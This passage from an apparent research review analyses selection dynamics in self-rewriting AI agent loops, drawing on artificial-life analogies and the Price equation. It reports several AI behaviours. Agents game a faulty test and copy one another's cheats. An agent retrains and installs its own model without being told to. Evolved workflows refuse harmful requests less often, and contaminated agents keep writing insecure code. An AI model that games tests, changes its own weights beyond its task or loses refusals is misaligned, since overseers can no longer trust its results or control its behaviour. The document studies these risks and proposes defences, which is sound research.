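Free riders have little to exploit when each agent works alone and is scored on its own results. DGM's agents each carry a complete scaffold and cannot run one another's code, so *c* is close to zero. An agent that omits a necessary tool solves fewer tasks. Agents can still inherit useless code along with useful code, but they gain nothing from another agent's work.

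Shared memory lets agents benefit from notes they didn't help write. Suppose four agents can read one another's notes. Each agent's notes raise all four scores by 2 points, but writing them lowers the author's score by 3 points because it leaves less time for tasks. If everyone writes, each agent gains 8 − 3 = 5 points. If one stops, it gains 6 points and the others gain 3 each. Selection on individual scores then favours agents that don't write, until nobody does and the gain is zero.

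Entries in a skill library, a shared store of code and instructions that agents reuse, can also free ride. If the library keeps the entries that agents retrieve most often, an entry whose description fits every task may survive whether or not it helps. These are predictions from the model, not observations of agent loops.

### Borrowing in the Mendel Gödel Machine

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), published in August 2026, deliberately passes information between lineages. It pairs two agents from different lineages that have attempted the same task, where at least one failed. If only one failed, that agent receives the records of both attempts, looks for a useful difference in behaviour, and edits its own code to use it. If both failed, the agent from the better lineage makes the edit. Agents do not exchange source files, and the child belongs to the lineage of the agent that was edited. MGM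 also favours test tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes two lineages more likely to have attempted the same task.

Liu and colleagues measured what this borrowing contributed on 60 Polyglot tasks. With the same budget of 200 task runs, a version without borrowing reached 74.6%, compared with about 93% for the full system. The difference of almost 19 points is a rough estimate of how much performance is lost when agents can't borrow. The version without borrowing scored below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though it could compare one agent's attempts at several tasks and the Huxley-Gödel Machine cannot. Differences of a few points may therefore be luck, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their resources allowed few independent runs.

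MGM meets some of the conditions for free riding. Lineages share the records and are in frequent contact, and a lineage gets no credit when another uses its idea. A lineage could therefore benefit from others' discoveries and then compete with them to reproduce. But a lineage that adopts an idea writes its own working version and no longer needs the source, whereas a Tierra parasite needs a host every time it reproduces. The adopting lineage's child must also earn its own score. Bacteria that acquire a useful gene from another strain are a closer comparison than parasites.

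The channel can also spread flawed behavior. If an agent passed a task through a loophole, its record would show a success next to another agent's failure, and the editor might copy the loophole. MGM withholds the private tests and their results from the agents during evolution, which makes some loopholes harder to find but does not remove them. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious edit can persist in an agent's descendants.

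### Unwanted code that descendants keep

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether such persistence happens. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable form) that reinserted hidden code into every new version of itself, even when the source code was clean.

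Roesner and Kohno exposed three self-rewriting agents (SICA, Hyperagents and a version of DGM with a modified diagnosis prompt) to contaminated tasks, then tested whether later versions wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. In the most successful experiments, nearly every solution from the exposed agents was insecure, while agents that evolved on clean tasks wrote none with the same flaw. The exposed agents had written the flaw into their own tools or standing instructions. This did not happen with every model, and in preliminary tests the standard DGM prompt, which asks for general improvements, had produced no tools containing the flaw.

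The researchers then let one contaminated agent from each system evolve for another four to ten generations. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to ordinary tasks were insecure afterwards.

| Tasks used for further evolution | Modified DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contaminated tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks | 27 | 30 | 30 |
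| Tasks designed to remove this habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks had almost no effect on the habit because the insecure code still worked, so the agents lost no points for it. The selection term in the Price equation was near zero, and faithful copying preserved the habit. The general security tasks penalised it too rarely to remove it. Removal worked only with tasks designed by people who already knew what to look for, and even then only Hyperagents deleted the unwanted instruction completely. SICA kept a weaker form of it, and DGM added a safe tool but left the unsafe one in place.

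SICA's committee of AI reviewers examines each proposed change, but it let the contamination through. Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer, which approved a harmful change in the first generation, accepting the argument that the agent needed it to pass its tests. The reviewer objected in the next generation.

This contamination resembles a parasite in that the agent's own editing process copies it. Unlike the hidden code in Thompson's compiler, it did not reinsert itself. It first spread because it raised the score on the contaminated tasks, and later remained because nothing selected against it. Isolating the lineages from one another would not have helped, since the contamination entered through the tasks and passed from parent to child.

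### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up a habit without inheriting any code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

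Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the opening round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this early cheating largely to a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

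Cheats could still influence other agents after being rejected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. When a planted record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Seeing a cheat seems to give agents both permission and a method, because it shows them working code for a test that every honest solution fails.

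Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison may overstate the neighbours' influence, since agents working on a problem where cheating is common will also have more cheating neighbours. The experiments that changed only the planted record are stronger evidence. On one problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

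Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that an earlier study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may change with the model version or the setting.

Cheating in Vaid's experiments spread by contagion rather than by parasitism in Ray's sense. A Tierra parasite lacks a routine it needs to reproduce, so it runs its host's routine each time, and it spreads by leaving offspring. In Vaid's experiments, no agent reproduced, and the models' weights stayed fixed. Every agent that cheated wrote its own code in the experiment that checked for this. An agent that had learned the cheat could keep using it even if the first cheater disappeared. Imitation gave the imitator a passing result but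 didn't benefit the first cheater.

The distinction affects the remedy. Blocking access to a host's code stops a Tierra parasite, but it would not stop an agent that has seen a cheat even once from imitating it. In a self-rewriting loop, imitating the cheat would add to the transmission term of the Price equation, and a test that rewarded the cheat would add to the selection term.

How long an imitated habit lasts is less clear. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only written notes from the previous agent, the figures were 39% and 32%. Loops pass on code and notes rather than whole conversations, so the habit might fade unless an agent writes it into its scaffold. Vaid's experiments don't test this, because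 the agents did not edit their scaffolds.

### Isolation, records and credit

Complete isolation stops lineages from exploiting or imitating one another, but it also blocks useful ideas. MGM's comparison suggests that this loss can be large. Isolation also blocks warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, when an honest agent named the faulty test in a chat message, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 of 84. Timing mattered, as 82% of warned agents cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

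Partial isolation may keep more of the benefit of exchange. Stringmol's grid limited contact to neighbours, which let some populations survive, although most still died out. A loop could keep several groups of agents apart and let them exchange only changes that had passed a separate test. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26% of agents where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another and 34% where links were random, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of that size.

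To trace a cheat into other lineages, people would need a provenance record as well as a record of each version's parent. The provenance record would name the agent that a borrowed idea came from, the attempt that inspired the change and the test that attempt had passed. The loop has to record the source when it makes the edit, because MGM's agents rewrite borrowed ideas in their own code and comparing files later would not be enough. The record takes little storage, but somebody has to investigate the suspect descendants, and knowing where code came from doesn't reveal whether it is harmful. In Stringmol, for example, new parasites passed the replicators' checks because they descended from replicators.

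A loop could counter free riding directly by scoring each library entry by its contribution, which means removing one entry at a time and measuring how far the agents' scores fall. For 40 entries, this takes 40 extra tests, which would cost $14,000 at the $350 that DGM's 60-task test cost in 2025. An entry that adds 2 points would also be hard to detect, since the difference between two independent scores of about 50% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. If two entries do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear worthless.

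Selecting whole teams removes the need to measure each agent's contribution. In the example of four agents sharing notes, a team of four writers gains an average of 5 points per agent, while a team with one free rider gains 3.75. Selection between teams therefore favours writing notes, even though the free rider does best within its own team. However, each score requires running four agents, and a free rider can persist in a team that is strong for other reasons.

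Neither kind of credit helps if the test is faulty, because an entry that exploits a loophole would appear to contribute most. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many cheats from getting the label that encourages copying. Keeping these checks outside the agents' code would prevent tampering and also stop the agents from evolving to drop them. Stringmol's replicators lost their burdensome defences when parasites became rare, and agents that spend their own resources on checks could lose them in the same way.

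## Abilities and habits that were never selected for

A test measures only a small part of what an agent does, but selection on the score can change the rest too. An ability that earns points may be a component of a harder ability and so make the harder one easier to develop. A change that helps on the tested tasks may also help on untested ones. A trait that adds nothing to the score can spread because high-scoring agents happen to have it. Breeders call this a correlated response.

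### Stepping stones to a hard function

*The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami, 2003) describes an Avida experiment about EQU, a logic function that compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's programs have only one logic instruction, NAND, and need at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement to perform EQU.

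In 50 populations, programs earned extra processor time for performing the function EQU and eight simpler functions. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none. *The artificial life lesson*, an essay by a company that builds self-adapting software, concludes from this that complex behaviour evolves when the environment rewards the intermediate steps.

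A rough calculation shows why the steps matter. Suppose a function needs five changes, and a mutant has a 1% chance of containing any given one. Finding all five takes about 500 mutants if each change brings a reward when it appears, so that the population keeps it, but about ten billion if only the complete set brings a reward and all five must arrive together. Real populations fall in between, because an unrewarded change can survive for a while by luck.

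The first programs that performed EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but EQU also depended on many of the earlier mutations that separated them from the original ancestor. Some of the earlier mutations were harmful when they first appeared. No single simpler function was required, so EQU could evolve by many routes.

EQU carried a reward, so the ability to perform it was selected for. No reward favoured being close to EQU, but rewards for simpler functions had brought some populations within a mutation or two of it before any program could perform it.

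This makes it hard to forecast abilities from a list of rewarded tasks. EQU was rewarded in both sets of populations, with very different results. Even when the simpler functions were all rewarded too, 27 populations did not evolve EQU within the experiment. If each run has a 46% chance of producing an ability, it takes five runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and most self-rewriting loops have had one to three runs per setting. The list can also omit the pressure that matters. In experiments by Zaman and colleagues, parasites drove hosts to evolve a hard function that earned no extra reward. A steady rise in the score is not a reliable guide either, because the path to an ability may include versions that score worse, as happened twice in the ancestry of DGM's best agent.

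A language model can make all five changes in one edit, so the lack of rewarded steps protects less against an unwanted ability in an agent loop than it did in Avida. Some improvements still build on earlier ones. For example, a procedure for picking the best of several attempts is useless until the agent makes several attempts. Zhang and colleagues also point to one agent in DGM's archive, node 24, whose descendants produced a burst of further improvements.

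Researchers could forecast an ability more directly by measuring how close the agents already are to having it. They could take agents from different stages of a run, have one fixed editor try to add the ability to each, and count the edits needed. If later agents need fewer edits, that would be a warning even if no agent had the ability yet.

### Moving an evolved scaffold to another model

DGM evolved its scaffolds with one model per benchmark. Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent, without evolving either agent further.

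| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. They clearly do on SWE-bench, where the evolved agent did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used during its evolution. On Polyglot, the two Claude models gained only about three tasks each, which could be chance. The gains may have been small because the Polyglot run mostly corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

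Most of the jump from 19.0% to 59.5% probably reflects ability the model already had. With the starting agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than its predecessor, which suggests that the scaffold, with its clumsy file tool, was limiting both. The original gain has a similar explanation, since it only brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about the level the model already reached in the human-designed OpenHands.

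The line between using an ability better and gaining a new one isn't sharp. If a model solves a certain kind of task in one attempt out of ten, a scaffold that makes ten independent attempts and always recognises a correct one will succeed 65% of the time. This would look like a new skill to users. But if the model never solves such a task, more attempts won't help, and the scaffold has to add something else, such as a tool that does part of the work.

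Whether an ability comes from the model or from selection in the loop matters for safety. If an evolved scaffold brings out a dangerous skill that the model already had, shutting down the loop does not remove the skill, since anyone with the model could write a similar scaffold. Testing a new model inside a poor scaffold can also badly underestimate its abilities. And a loop's agents can suddenly gain abilities without any selection when somebody upgrades the model.

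Improvements can also transfer between kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of DGM on only the Python tasks in Polyglot and tested its best agent on other languages, including Rust, C++ and Go. It did much better than the starting agent and nearly as well as an agent evolved on all the languages. This is unsurprising if the gains came from general tools for reading and editing files, which work the same way in every language. Improvements don't always transfer. AIDE²'s agents improved on outside benchmarks, but the agents from Ren and colleagues' later run of DGM did not.

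### How a useless habit can spread

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter snouts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the foxes to illustrate how training an AI model for one behaviour can change others.

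The same can happen in a self-rewriting loop. Suppose four of ten agents have a new search tool that raises their scores, so they produce three offspring each while the other six produce one each. At the start, four of the ten agents (40%) also write everything they read, including passwords, to a log file, which doesn't affect their scores. By chance, three of those four have the search tool.

The ten agents leave 18 offspring. With faithful copying, ten of these have the habit, nine from parents with the tool and one from the parent without it. The average number of offspring is 1.8, and the Price equation gives

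$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}=\frac{1.0-1.8\times 0.4}{1.8}\approx 0.16$$

so the habit rises from 40% to 56% in one generation, although the test never rewarded it. Over time it levels off at 75%, its share among the agents with the tool. Once every agent has the tool, the habit no longer goes together with a higher score.

Small archives can produce more extreme results. If all later agents descend from the one where the tool first appeared, they also inherit its other habits. A loop with only one lineage, such as AIDE², passes on everything in an accepted version until a later edit removes it.

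In the example, the tool and the log are separate pieces of code, so people can delete the log without lowering the score. Sometimes the same code both raises the score and causes the habit. An instruction never to give up on a task might raise the score but also make the agent carry on when a user asks it to stop. Deleting it would lower the score, so later rounds would tend to restore the instruction. To find out which case applies, researchers can remove the suspected code and measure both the score and the habit again.

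Soubki and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. They first simulated a simple system with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some answers also had an unrelated trait. Training made the trait more frequent when it was more common among good answers, and rarer when it was more common among bad ones.

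They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every hint in a later test where every hint was wrong. When only 10% or 25% were right, or when it trained without hints, the model largely ignored the test hints.

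The simulation is a better analogy for floppy ears than the arithmetic is, because following hints in the arithmetic earned rewards. With four options, a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so following hints was closer to a shortcut than to a side effect. Still, nobody had asked for a model that accepts whatever the user suggests, and nobody could have told from the training score that it had become one.

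In both experiments the Price equation closely matched the measured changes, but Soubki and colleagues stress that it accounts for each step's change and does not forecast the rest of training. They recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training and suggest subtracting a penalty for such a trait from the reward, though this requires knowing in advance which trait to look for.

### Agents that refuse less often

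Coding benchmarks rarely reward agents for refusing harmful requests, because the benchmark tasks are legitimate. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a similar point with a theoretical model of selection among copies of an AI agent. If an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, it rewards the agent for going ahead in every situation, even when a person would want it to stop.

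In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to refusals and other safe habits when agents change themselves. They call such harmful drift "misevolution". Their clearest example of selection used AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, which are the sequences of model calls an agent makes. AFlow started with a single call to the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and spent 20 rounds improving the workflow on short programming problems. The researchers then tested the best workflow on requests for harmful code.

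Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The evolved workflow appeared harmless. It made three independent attempts at each task, then combined them or chose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended toward the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful one.

The three attempts could account for nearly all of the drop. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. Attempts at the same request are not fully independent, because a model refuses some requests almost every time, so the true rate should be somewhat higher, which is consistent with the measured 5.6%.

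This is a correlated response because the same piece of code has both effects. Preferring complete answers helps with programming problems, but it also works against refusals, which are the least complete answers. DGM's later agents also made several attempts and used a model to pick the best. Judging from AFlow, they may therefore refuse less often than the agent they started from. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in DGM's agents, but SWE-bench and Polyglot don't test for refusals. The researchers also warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a loop could amplify the problem from one generation to the next.

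Memory had a similar effect without any selection among agents. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. With these notes, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, though its weights had not changed. Because the comparison was with an agent that had no notes, it is unclear whether the strategies caused the drop in refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done the same.

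In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent kept a memory of its conversations and the ratings users gave. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and by round 60 was giving refunds far too readily. One rewarded event was apparently enough to establish the habit, so a check every 50 rounds could have missed the change. But this was a single simulation with ten test questions per check, so the exact timing means little.

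Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents write tools that are unsafe to reuse. In each of 25 cases, the agent could write a tool for a harmless task, such as extracting an archive of files, and then faced a similar task that contained a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound tool. The researchers built every case around a known type of vulnerability, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. It is also unclear how much of the risk comes from reuse, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

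Simple instructions helped only partly. When a prompt told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety reminder to AFlow's final step raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

AIDE² measured a different habit, so its results don't necessarily conflict with these. Its agents apparently hacked rewards less often as they evolved. AIDE² scored solutions on private data, which penalises some kinds of reward hacking, whereas nothing in AFlow's search penalised helping with a harmful request. The same loop could easily make agents more honest about test results and less willing to refuse harmful requests. A finding that self-rewriting improved one safety-related habit is therefore weak evidence about another, unless the score affects both in the same way.

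### An agent that replaced its own model

Unplanned changes can also come from a single repair. In September 2026 the security company Irregular published experiments on a system in which one open model powered both an application and the coding agent that maintained it. The agent's task was to fix the application's wrong answers. According to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, the agent traced the problem to the shared model, then trained it further and installed the new version without being told to do either.

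The new model then ran the application and all future copies of the agent. Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned earlier, and could store sensitive information in the model, which the model later repeated. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. They did not reliably complete the whole process.

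The agent made an edit that was reasonable for the task, but the edit also changed the agent's behavior well beyond that task. No selection took place. In the Price equation, a lost refusal of this kind would belong to the transmission term, which covers changes between parent and offspring, so a better test for choosing parents would not prevent it.

DGM's agents could not change their models' weights because the models ran behind an interface that gave no access to them. As more organisations run open models on their own machines, agents will often have that access unless someone blocks it. Bobadilla-Suarez argued that audits of the weights should also cover the scaffold. Irregular's experiments show that audits of the scaffold also need to cover the weights, since an agent assigned to edit ordinary code may change them. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may modify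 the model, and requiring separate tests and approval before anyone uses a modified model.

### What varied tasks favour

Selecting agents on a wider range of tasks might reduce unwanted habits. Weco AI, which built AIDE², expects variety to favour general methods, because a trick that works on only one kind of task adds little to the average score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, leads to a more worrying prediction that, when a model's weights are trained with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is to work out what earns the reward and do that.

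The two views share the premise that varied training environments favour general strategies. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds spread evenly over a number of environments. A skill that works in only one environment can earn rewards in at most 100 rounds if there are ten environments, and in at most two if there are 500. A strategy that works everywhere can earn rewards in all 1,000 rounds in either case. The two views differ on which general strategy benefits.

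*Physics of RL*, an online essay, presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be. A reader's comment on the essay points out that reward-seeking must also transfer between environments more easily than the AI model can learn each local skill.

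The tests should also affect whether reward-seeking beats an honest general method. If an agent can only pass a test by doing the task, both strategies score the same. But if 5% of the tasks that an honest agent fails have a loophole, the reward-seeker gains a small advantage that can compound over many rounds. Adding tasks can increase this advantage, because people check 500 tests less carefully than ten.

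Experiments on a related question have given mixed results. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of the model o3 from different stages of its training that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two experiments used different models and different kinds and amounts of training, so the second result doesn't refute the first. Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training.

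It is also uncertain how far the argument applies to scaffolds. When weights are frozen, a loop can't reinforce a tendency inside the model and can only keep code and prompts that bring it out. AIDE²'s final agent has one such prompt, a reminder that a hidden test will score the solution. The reminder is a general method because it applies to every task, and a mild form of reward-seeking because it directs the model's attention to the score. With a sound private test, such a prompt encourages robust code, but in a loop with leaky visible tests, the corresponding prompt might be an instruction to pass those tests by any means.

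An experiment on scaffolds would therefore need to vary both the range of tasks and the quality of the scoring. Some runs would select agents on a few kinds of task and others on many, with the same total number of tasks, budget and starting agent. Half the runs in each group would use sound tests, and half tests with known loopholes. If variety mainly favours general methods, agents from the varied runs should do better on new tasks without cheating more. If van der Weij and colleagues' prediction carries over to scaffolds, those agents should cheat more on new tasks, at least if the tests used to select them had loopholes.

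The final measurement should use tasks on which the instructions and the test conflict, like the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments, because on other tasks agents that pursue the score behave the same as agents that just do good work. All the evolved scaffolds should run on the same frozen model, so that any difference comes from the scaffolds. Researchers could then delete every line that mentions tests or scores and measure again to see whether those lines cause the behaviour.

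The experiment would need several runs of each kind, because the rate of cheating may vary between runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then with ten runs of each kind the difference between two kinds has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the experiment would usually detect a true difference of 13 points or more. This would take 40 runs in total, so the experiment would need a loop that selects on scores but is much faster and cheaper than AIDE².
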